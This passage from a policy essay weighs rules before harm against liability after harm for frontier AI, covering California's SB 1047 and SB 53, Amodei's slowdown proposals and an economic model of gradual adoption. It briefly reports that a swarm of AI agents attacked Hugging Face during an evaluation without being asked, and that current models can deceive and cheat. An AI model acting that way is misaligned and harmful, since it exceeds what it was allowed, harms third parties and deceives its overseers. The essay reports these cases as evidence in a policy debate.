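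The last column uses a trend that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 could manage tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks. That is an eightfold increase, or one doubling every four months. If the trend continued, legislators who took twelve months to pass a law would start when models could do 12-hour tasks and finish when models could do 96-hour tasks, or more than two working weeks.

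The trend toward longer tasks shows that a law can be out of date by the time it applies, but not how close a catastrophe is. A model that can write software for two weeks without help may be no better at making a nerve agent, and its developer's safeguards may have improved too.

The European figure also overstates how long a determined government would need. The 2021 proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models, so lawmakers had to add them after ChatGPT appeared, and the final act deliberately gave companies time to prepare. Legislatures can move much faster in an emergency. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

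Preparing before a catastrophe also makes it easier to respond to one. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, describes the origins of the 1938 drug law. A company had sold a liquid medicine for strep throat without testing it for toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress already favored a drug safety law, so legislators didn't have to start from nothing. Inspectors could also collect the medicine that patients hadn't yet drunk, whereas nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

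Past laws give a rough idea of D, L and C. There is no comparable record for G, because no AI system has caused a catastrophe and people disagree about whether smaller harms would give enough warning.

### What different versions of the argument have to prove

The argument for acting early is strongest against disasters from which humanity would never recover, such as extinction or permanent loss of control over AI. Its supporters have to show that a model could cause such a disaster and that no lesser disaster would come early enough to prompt a law. They can't observe either directly, so they reason from capability tests and near misses.

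In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues for acting before a catastrophe. That July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, although nobody had asked them to. The attack injured no one and did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

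That estimate puts about eight to fourteen months between the warning and a far worse event. California took about 23 months to get from SB 1047 to a weaker law in force, so if Amodei is right, a government that began only after the attack and moved at that speed would be too late. But Amodei offered these figures as a worry, not a measurement. A country could also recover from hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the figures are weak evidence about extinction, although he expects the possible damage to keep growing.

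A more modest argument for acting before a catastrophe assumes that society recovers but the first victims never get their losses back. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on controlling AI through the chips it runs on, accepts that policymakers often prefer to impose costs after harm. It makes an exception for harm so large that nobody could pay for it afterwards, and says catastrophic risks are often of this kind.

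Supporters of this version of the argument don't need to show that AI is advancing quickly, because a law passed after the first disaster does nothing for its victims, even if it comes ten years before the second. They do need evidence about how much harm a model could do and how much its developer could pay, which is the judgment-proof problem. They also have to show that the rule would prevent enough harm to justify its cost. Pointing to deaths isn't enough, since societies allow driving even though people die in car crashes.

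A third argument is that regulators need time to build expertise. Even if Congress can pass a law in six weeks, it can't create a competent regulator in that time. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that regulators currently have limited expertise and little access to information about frontier models. They recommend that governments start with broad principles and leave more specific rules for later, while closely watching how developers apply the principles and urgently building up their own staff and knowledge.

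The evidence for this version is the easiest to get, since anyone can count a regulator's technical staff and find out what access they have. Drug regulation again suggests that the process is slow. The 1938 law gave officials only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. Congress extended this to 180 days and required clinical trials only in 1962, after another drug had caused birth defects. But a shortage of expertise supports only fairly mild steps, such as hiring and requiring companies to share information. It gives no reason to let an inexperienced regulator decide which models the public may use.

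### Licensing and approval

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early statement of the case. The group included researchers at universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper identifies three problems that make mistakes harder to correct. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, so a developer may release a model without knowing what it can do. Safeguards on a released model may fail to stop misuse. Models can also spread quickly through theft or open release, and a new law may not reach every copy.

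Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and make sure that developers complied. They discussed licences for releasing a frontier model, and possibly for developing one, but presented these as options and warned about overregulation. Their proposed standards included risk assessments before release, outside experts to examine the model, and further assessments if new dangers were discovered.

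*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) went further on emergency powers. It called on governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if worrying capabilities appeared. It also recommended holding developers liable for harms they could reasonably foresee and prevent. In the timing test, a power that already exists cuts L from years to the time an official needs to use it. A government could hold such a power without using it, so this demands much less than requiring a licence for every model.

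*Certified Safe* describes a possible full licensing system. It uses approval regulation, under which a company can't sell a product, and sometimes can't even develop it, until a regulator has seen evidence of its safety and given permission. The design follows the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, and would apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

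The company would first apply for permission to train. It would describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's abilities would develop and show that its security was adequate. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the company would plan an experiment to test each one. The company would then run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the company would receive a document stating how it could legally deploy the model and what safety measures it had to maintain.

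In the railway station case, the regulator could have required a working filter for questions about chemical weapons before release, and asked for a demonstration that it blocked them. The public would then have relied on a test before March rather than on an auditor or a lawsuit afterwards.

*Certified Safe* cites the FAA's record as evidence that this can work. American commercial aviation had two deaths between 2010 and the paper's publication, with more than ten million flights a year. But aircraft inspectors know what a safe wing looks like, partly because they have studied a century of crashes. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements for a safe model, or reliable experiments to test each one. A company might also use a model internally without permission. The paper's most urgent recommendations are therefore to improve the tests, work out what requirements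 a model must meet before release, and get better at tracking computing power. These steps are meant to make approval possible later, but it is unclear whether the tests can become good enough.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In 2024 Anthropic objected to letting California officials judge the contents of a safety plan before any harm had occurred, but in 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to be able to block a model's release. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so early legislation was likely to create pointless work while missing the real dangers. In the meantime, Anthropic supported disclosure laws to gather evidence for better rules. He now thinks that evidence exists, mainly because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model showed that AI could threaten computer security on a national scale.

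His June proposal also follows the example of the FAA. Independent testers would examine every AI model above a computing power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could stop or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI development as well as test its products. His reasons were that AI had started to speed up AI research, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He proposes that each frontier developer give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian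 states.

A slowdown helps only if people use the extra time well. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those problems directly, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That is plausible, but the research might not produce better safeguards, and then the slowdown would only postpone the danger.

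Amodei also wants companies to start setting standards themselves because laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to let in evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, also endorsed the essay. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he doubted research would slow but thought companies could hold back what they developed. Holding back a release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were still being tested.

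The idea already had support among the companies' staff. By late July, 1,134 people had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, according to a copy of the signatures (akrolsmir, 2026). In October 2025, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had asked for more, signing a call to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it had public support and scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe.

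In November Amodei turned his plan into principles for a law, detailed in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as release. A company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also stop a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The law would apply only to frontier companies and wouldn't protect them from civil liability.

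If capabilities double every four months, a wait of 60 to 90 days equals half to three-quarters of a doubling. The wait would slow progress by less than that, because people could keep working on the next model, though without using the new one to help. The capability thresholds might matter more, but Amodei proposes no values for them, so nobody can yet say how much the law would slow development.

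### A model of gradual adoption

Amodei's argument that delay gives society time to learn has a counterpart in economics. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) asked how quickly society should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous.

The model economy has many sectors, such as education and banking. Each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster at an unknown date. If it does, every sector that uses it suffers damage, and some of those sectors can't switch back. The damage is larger if the technology is more powerful.

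Let μ be the current probability that a disaster will ever happen. It falls with each quiet year, because a disaster that was going to happen might have happened by now. A sector should switch only when

α·Q_N − Q_O > μ·λ·η·[Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)·Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output the sector would gain now. Q_N and Q_O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss. If there is going to be a disaster, it arrives at a rate of λ per year, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The square brackets contain what the sector would then lose, which is the future output of the old technology plus the amount by which the damage, δ, exceeds the new technology's output. The discount rate ρ and the growth rates g_N and g_O convert future losses into present ones.

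At first the danger outweighs the gain in most sectors. As μ falls and the new technology improves, the sectors with the least to lose should switch to it first and the most dangerous ones last.

In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent chance of disaster, which is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. The best adoption path takes about 40 years to reach every sector if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

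Faster growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, but only when a disaster would do more damage than the technology produces. Faster growth makes the technology more powerful, so a later disaster does more damage. And when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay sacrifices only a small share of them. In sectors with smaller possible damage, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

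Left alone, companies adopt the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it might cause. A tax that made each sector pay for the rest of its expected damage would fix this completely. If the government can't set a different tax for each sector, it can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

The model supports slow adoption more clearly than it supports rules before harm. Acemoglu and Lensman note that taxing companies for the damage after a disaster would work in essentially the same way, though they doubt that a government would collect the tax. Liability would also work if it made companies pay in full. The reason to act first must therefore come from outside the model, and the most likely one is that companies couldn't pay for the damage.

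The model's most important assumption is that society learns about the danger just by waiting, however few sectors use the technology. But people discovered some chatbot harms only because millions of teenagers and adults were using chatbots. If use is the main way to learn, faster adoption can be better, especially where people can easily reverse it. Acemoglu and Lensman leave this possibility to future research.

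The model also covers only where people use a technology, not how companies develop it, so it leaves out accidents during testing. It also assumes that the new technology grows more slowly than the discount rate, which is 4 percent in the example. Some company heads expect AI to bring much faster growth than that. The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and legislators shouldn't treat them as a timetable for AI.

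### Could it justify any restriction?

Almost any new technology might conceivably cause irreversible harm. If that possibility were enough to justify acting early, governments could have banned electricity. Supporters of early rules answer this objection by limiting what the rules cover. Anderljung and colleagues propose them only for the most capable general models, the paper on computing power proposes them only for risks that later payment can't address, and Amodei proposes them only for four named dangers.

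The timing test also excludes some cases. Inspectors could recall the poisonous medicine in 1937, and Congress could pass a law before most future patients took an untested drug. More than 100 people died because the country waited, which is a strong reason to regret waiting, but the country could still correct its mistake. A supporter of early AI rules has to explain why the same would not be true of AI.

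The test can't determine how much to restrict, because a 60-day wait and a permanent ban would both be in place before the harm. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects even a pause, because he expects great benefits from powerful AI, believes companies can build it safely and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. He and Casar could agree on every premise about when to act and still disagree about how likely a disaster is.

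If AI speeds up medical research, a slowdown will mean that some patients die who would have been cured, and nobody will be able to compensate them either. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Because both acting and waiting risk irreversible harm, irreversibility alone can't decide the question. A legislator has to compare the lives at risk on both sides, using probabilities that nobody knows well. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that rules written in advance may also miss the harm that actually occurs.

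### Who gains from early rules?

A large company can more easily pay for lawyers and testers and withstand months of delay than a small one, so strict rules may protect it from competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he asked everyone to slow down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued that regulation for companies with "armies of lawyers" would let the leaders write the rules and shut out rivals. He also complained that Amodei had no plan for controlling the officials who would control AI.

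Karpf thinks an unregulated race would produce the worst outcomes, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. That is a reason for lawmakers to write the rules without relying on the companies to tell them what the rules should contain. Le Pogam's objection, by contrast, applies to public rules as well.

Exempting smaller companies, as Amodei proposes, protects a start-up that builds products with someone else's model, but not a company trying to catch up with the leaders, which would face the full cost of the rules just as it became a serious competitor. Requiring approval before training would burden that company most, since it would need permission before it had anything to sell. A duty to report incidents would cost little by comparison. So the danger of entrenching the leaders is a good reason to prefer cheaper rules where they would work, but it doesn't show that waiting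 for a catastrophe would be better.

We also can't judge from Amodei's interests whether he is right about the risk. Anthropic has made some sacrifice by delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. But it has set a wait of only 14 days before a new frontier model can help build the next one, far less than Amodei wants the law to require. A company in a close race has an obvious reason to ask for a rule that also binds its rivals.

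### Would development move elsewhere?

If one country restricts AI, companies may train their models in another, or foreign rivals may overtake them. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to keep China down and preserve American dominance. With both governments opposed, the global agreement Amodei hoped for looked distant.

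According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A one-year halt in the United States alone could therefore erase the lead. If a 60- to 90-day wait delayed American progress by its full length, it would use up between a sixth and a half of the lead, and the wait would apply again to each much more capable model. Amodei would try to preserve the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and to data centres abroad. That might work, but the plan's safety would then depend on how well a separate policy succeeds.

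Companies are less likely to escape a rule by moving abroad if it applies to the sale of a model. The EU AI Act covers companies that offer a model in Europe no matter where they trained it, so moving the computers abroad doesn't exempt them, and few companies would want to give up such a large market. A licence to train is easier to escape because it applies where the training happens. But a rule about sales can't stop a foreign developer from losing control of a model it never sold in Europe, or stop an attacker abroad from using such a model.

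## The case for open standards and liability after harm

People who prefer open standards worry that a rule binding every company will do little good if it requires the wrong precautions. They think nobody yet knows which precautions work, so a government that writes detailed rules now will probably write some bad ones. They would rather rely on published safety plans and liability.

Anthropic made the fullest version of this case in two letters about California's SB 1047 in the summer of 2024. The company has since changed its mind about much of the argument, but it is still worth testing because California's current law follows part of it.

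### Why early rules might be bad ones

By July 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety plan of its kind in the industry, was less than a year old. The company described such plans as "wet clay". Amodei and other leaders had spent months drafting the policy, but staff still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

Anthropic expected state officials to do worse, because they had never built a frontier model. It also warned that detailed rules could lock the industry into poor methods. Suppose a law in 2024 had required every developer to ask its model a fixed list of questions about chemical weapons and count the refusals. Companies would have hired people to run that test, and auditors would have learned to check it. Two years later the danger might come from agents that work for hours with laboratory software, which the fixed questions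 would not test. Developers would still be paying for the old test, and some would point to their scores as proof of safety.

Some members of Congress agreed. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) quotes Representative Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the House science committee, as calling SB 1047's requirements "premature" because the science of AI safety was underdeveloped.

The argument is weaker against some rules than others. Companies have protected secrets from thieves for decades, so a duty to secure model weights relies on fairly settled knowledge, while a duty to prove that a model can't help build a weapon doesn't. Lock-in is also less of a danger if an agency can revise the rules without a new law. But Anthropic objected to giving an agency that much freedom too, because the agency might be unpredictable or follow a political agenda. Legislators have to trade the risk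 of lock-in against the risk of an unpredictable or political agency.

### What SB 1047 let the state enforce

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Anthropic's first letter was about the 3 July version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). That version covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations.

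The developer's safety plan had to give "reasonable assurance" that the company would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe. The plan had to name the tests the company would run and the results that would be good enough, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Every year, a senior officer had to certify under penalty of perjury that the company was complying. The certificate went to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, whose guidance developers would have to consider.

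The legislature left each company to choose its own tests, but the state could argue in court that they weren't good enough. From 2026, the state could seek a penalty for any breach, even if nobody was hurt or in danger. The penalty for a repeated breach could reach 30 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. A court could order the developer to shut down or delete the model, but only if the model had already caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

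If the company in the invented railway station attack had left a filter for questions about chemical weapons out of its plan, the July text would have let the attorney general sue in March, seven months before the attack, on the ground that the plan gave no reasonable assurance. This power to sue before harm occurs is the strongest point in the bill's favor. Anthropic worried about the opposite case, in which a company finds a better safeguard than a filter and has to defend it to officials who know only about filters.

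### What Anthropic wanted instead

On 23 July, Anthropic told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill if it were amended, chiefly so that the state would not judge the contents of safety plans before any harm occurred. Under its proposal, a court would compare a developer's plan with best practice after a catastrophe. The developer would share liability if the plan's shortcomings had materially contributed to the catastrophe, even if someone else had carried out the attack.

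The company whose plan had no filter would therefore have heard nothing from the state in March. After October, the families could show that the company had left its model open while its rivals had filters.

Anthropic argued that developers know their own models best and can change a safeguard in a week, while changing a regulation might take a year. It wrote that private firms lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, and liability would give them a reason to use what they know. Anthropic also hoped to win over people who doubted that such risks existed, since they could choose to take no precautions at their own peril. But the people in the railway station would share that peril without having any say in the decision.

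The proposal kept the state's power to act against an imminent catastrophic risk. The attorney general might have used that power in May, when the company's staff noticed the questions about toxic gas, though a court could have doubted that an attack five months away was imminent. She would also have had to find out about the questions in time. Anthropic asked for 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, because a short deadline might distract the people dealing with it, but 15 days may be too long when the danger is imminent.

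Liability of this kind works best for disasters that cost more than $500 million, the bill's damage threshold, but less than the developer can pay. Anthropic's letter contained no answer to the judgment-proof problem, which arises when damages exceed what the developer can pay.

### A court needs a standard too

Anthropic's case depends on the claim that nobody knows the best practices, yet its proposal would have had a court decide whether a plan fell short of them. If an agency of specialists can't say what a careful developer does, a judge and jury seem unlikely to do better.

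Courts have some advantages over regulators, who have to guess in advance at every way a model might do harm. A jury hears the case after the disaster, when researchers know more. Experts testify for both sides, and the jury has to decide only whether one company should have taken a particular precaution that might have prevented the disaster.

These advantages all depend on hearing the case after the disaster, but the developer has to choose its precautions beforehand. It can only guess what a jury will think, and in Kolstad and colleagues' model, a very uncertain standard can lead firms to take too little care. Jurors who have just heard about sixty deaths may also find it hard to believe that skipping the test was reasonable. Strict liability would avoid the problem, but Anthropic asked for a standard of reasonable care.

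Comparing a developer with its rivals is also difficult, because if they all have weak plans, each looks normal. American courts have a partial answer. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges that sank in a storm, because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry could be careless. A court could decide the same about AI developers, but it would need its own view of what they should have done, and Anthropic thought officials lacked the knowledge to form one.

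Uncertainty about best practice is therefore a good reason not to write detailed rules, but it is a weaker reason to rely on liability than it seems. It is a reason to learn faster, and both agencies and courts could help with that.

### What the legislature changed

The Assembly Appropriations Committee amended the bill in mid-August. According to Tech Policy Press, the main changes included dropping the perjury penalties and the Frontier Model Division and replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The new standard concerned the precautions a company took, as in an ordinary negligence case, rather than how confident it could be in the result.

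| Question | Bill of 3 July | Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the state fine a developer when there is no harm or imminent threat? | Yes, for any breach | Only for failing to write, publish or follow a plan, or for lying about it | No |
| When can a court order a developer to stop or change something? | After harm, or when a threat is imminent | For the same few breaches, or when a catastrophic risk is imminent | At any time |
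| What must the plan achieve? | "Reasonable assurance" | Whatever the company decides | "Reasonable care" |
| Who writes official guidance? | A new Frontier Model Division | No new body | An existing state agency |
| How soon must a developer report an incident? | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| How does the plan's quality count in court? | Through jury instructions that the Division would propose | As a factor in the law itself | As a factor in the law, "relevant but not conclusive" |

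As the first two rows show, the California Legislature made fines harder to get but court orders easier. This may have made the bill better at preventing a disaster. A developer worth $100 billion would hardly notice a $10 million fine, but an order could keep a dangerous model off the market. The legislature also moved the first yearly audits up from 2028 to 2026.

On 21 August, Anthropic wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. Besides the court orders, it worried that the audits could bring back official control of the plans. Developers did not have to follow the state agency's guidance, but the agency would also write binding rules for auditors, who would check every duty in the bill, including reasonable care. If auditors judged reasonable care by the guidance, developers would in practice have to follow it.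 Anthropic did not expect this to happen, but thought the bill's wording allowed it.

In its August letter, Anthropic also thought serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years. It thought detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established, as they are for aircraft and cars. Serious misuse could therefore become possible a year or two before anyone was ready to write the rules. Anthropic recognised this dilemma and proposed adaptable regulation through outside auditors, liability, or a duty to have a safety process, with its contents left open.

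### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill picked out models by their size and cost. A small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, he wrote, and a law that ignored it could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not anyone used it for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted a law based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

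Wiener responded on the California State Senate website that the governor had accused the bill of both going too far and not going far enough. That is a fair description, but both complaints can be true, because a threshold based on size can cover harmless uses of large models and miss dangerous small ones. The final bill tried to fix this by having the state agency revise the computing thresholds every year from 2027, although the $100 million minimum would have remained for newly trained models.

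Ordinary negligence law has an advantage on this point because it has no threshold. If a small model contributes to a disaster, the victims can sue its developer even if no legislator anticipated that model.

Newsom, however, did not make that argument when he vetoed the bill. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and wrote that companies must adopt safety protocols. He vetoed the bill because he wanted a better rule for preventing harm, not because he preferred to rely on liability.

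### Requiring a process without prescribing its content

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a policy for frontier models. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to follow its advice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill did not set "any particular standards" for safety plans. Anthropic supported the bill, and Newsom signed it that September.

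A law of this kind requires the developer to answer questions in public about how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does to reduce them, how it protects the model weights, and what it will do in an emergency. The developer must then do what it said, but the state can't penalise it for giving a poor answer.

The July 2025 draft allowed very poor answers. A developer had to describe the extent to which it used outside testers, so it could presumably reply that it used none. If releasing a model would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer had to publish its reasons for going ahead, but nothing in the draft would have stopped the release.

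SB 1047's supporters said their bill also prescribed a process and left the content to companies. According to Kohler, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called it "a bare minimum for effective regulation" and praised it for requiring safety plans without dictating particular tests. He had a point, since the developer wrote the plan in every version of the bill. The main disagreement was over who decides whether the plan is good enough, and when. Under SB 1047, a court could decide before harm occurred if the attorney general sued. Under Anthropic's 2024 proposal, a court would decide after a catastrophe. SB 53 doesn't assign the decision to anyone, so the question would arise only if victims brought an ordinary negligence claim.

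This middle course is still useful because it produces evidence about what different developers do, which lawmakers lacked in 2024. It also places little burden on companies, since most of the largest already had such plans. If one method works, a legislature can later require it of all developers. Until then, the public depends on the quality of promises that companies write for themselves.

### When a company rewrites its own plan

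In 2024, Anthropic warned Newsom that if companies only had to publish their practices, they could declare very weak ones and face only public disapproval. It therefore wanted stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes.

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published roadmaps for safety work and reports on risk.

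There is a reasonable defence of the change. If one careful company stops and its rivals carry on, the world may be no safer, and the careful company loses its influence. A plan that nobody may change would also bring back the lock-in Anthropic warned about. But the pledge to pause was among the most demanding promises in the policy, and the company withdrew it because keeping it would have meant falling behind. This shows how a race affects safety spending, even at a company that had argued for such plans more strongly than most.

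SB 53 was already in force and would not have prevented a change like this, because the law lets a developer weaken its plan as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Publication helped outsiders notice the change, but they could do nothing about it.

This did not fully test Anthropic's 2024 proposal, because no law counted a poor plan against its developer after a catastrophe. Such a law might not have saved the pledge, though. A company that drops its promise to pause still compares well with its rivals if they have not made one either, and a disaster large enough to justify a pause may be too large for the company to pay for. A legal minimum for plans would protect promises better, but someone in government would have to set it.

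Anthropic now accepts more government action before harm occurs. By June 2026 Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a release, and the company has since drafted its own bill. The timing nearly matches the forecast in the August 2024 letter, but that forecast depended on best practices becoming established. A legislator could accept Amodei's evidence about the danger and still doubt that officials know which tests to require.

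### Opponents of both the rules and the liability

Much of the opposition to SB 1047 came from companies and investors that wanted neither the duties nor the new liability. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, made complaints similar to Anthropic's about vague standards and the lack of agreed tests. But Anthropic wanted to strengthen liability for catastrophes, while Andreessen Horowitz listed new civil liability among the bill's faults.

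The firm argued that the bill was unnecessary because existing law already makes it a crime to build a chemical weapon or attack a computer network. Those laws apply to someone who releases gas in a railway station, but they give the developer no reason to install a filter, since the developer has committed no crime.

The firm also noted that software companies usually owe little under injury law, because their contracts with users block many negligence claims for purely financial losses. This helps show how much the bill would have changed for a business customer whose software fails, but it has little bearing on the people killed at the station, who had no contract with the developer and whose losses were far more than financial.

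Andreessen Horowitz had a stronger case about the burden on small companies, and the July version was unclear in places about who counted as a developer. But part of the firm's evidence that the bill would soon reach start-ups was mistaken. In its letter, the firm mentioned at least three existing models above a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. The bill applied that threshold to the computing used to fine-tune, or further train, a model it already covered. The threshold for training a new model was more than three times higher. The firm has since helped to fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns for national AI rules instead of state ones.

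On 21 August, the same day as Anthropic's second letter, OpenAI (2024) objected on other grounds. It wrote that only the federal government should regulate frontier models, because weapons risks are a matter of national security and competing state agencies would spread scarce experts too thinly. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI's argument was about which government should act, so it would apply equally to a state liability law.

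The weakness of that argument in 2024 was that Congress showed little sign of acting, and Anthropic said in its August letter that it doubted Congress would act in time. OpenAI still prefers national rules, and Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, that it wanted them to be mandatory. The company has also become more willing to work with states, and supports the Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability.

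### Preparing for harm instead of forbidding it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share Anthropic's early doubts about rules before harm but put less faith in liability. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and that people will remain in control of it. They think approval and precaution suit AI poorly because a model's risks are hard to establish before people use it. They consider liability a better approach, but victims may struggle to prove what caused their injuries, and fear of lawsuits may discourage useful products.

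They prefer resilience, which means acting in advance to limit the damage when harm comes. In the railway station, this could mean gas detectors, stocks of antidote, staff who know how to clear the building, and closer checks on who buys the ingredients. These measures would save lives whichever model the attacker used, even if he learned the recipe from a library book, and they don't require anyone to predict what the next model can do.

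Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual practice of weighing a catastrophe by multiplying its harm by its probability. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes. AI catastrophes have no such record and no precise model, so estimates of their probability are personal judgments that often differ by a factor of ten or more. The 20 percent chance of disaster in Acemoglu and Lensman's example is open to this objection.

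Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want robust policies, which help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. These include requiring developers to be open about their safety work, protecting whistleblowers, collecting reports of incidents and hiring technical experts into government. Requiring a licence to build powerful models doesn't qualify, because licences may help to contain the danger if it is real, but leave a few large companies in control of the technology if it isn't. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

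The test is useful because people who disagree about the danger can still agree on many of the policies that pass. But if nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, opponents of stronger rules also can't say it is low enough to do without them. And detectors and antidotes help only with disasters that leave most of society functioning, so resilience is less useful against the permanent loss of control that worries many supporters of early rules.

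Their recommendation to cautiously pursue competition and the open release of models fits badly with the rest. They admit that it would make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever appeared, and their safeguard is that policymakers should be ready to change course. But a government can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, as it could revise a policy on detectors or reporting rules.

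They have kept to this view as the models have improved. In May 2026, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* answered a writer who thought new cyber and biological dangers justified limits on what companies may release. Passages quoted by the blogger Stephen Downes give three features of an extraordinary intervention: it restricts activity because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harms, limits the liberty of people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal processes of government.

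SB 1047 had the first two marks, since it would have banned the release of some models because of what other people might do with them. It lacked the third, because the legislature debated and amended it for months. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience. Detectors and antidotes cost money every year, and a politician who pays for them may never have a stopped attack to show voters.

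## The case for liability that applies to near misses

When Anthropic asked California in 2024 to make developers share liability after a catastrophe, it didn't explain how a bankrupt company would pay. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, shares Anthropic's doubts about detailed safety rules, but he thinks its alternative comes too late. He would make the developer pay earlier, while it is still solvent, if its model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a disaster.

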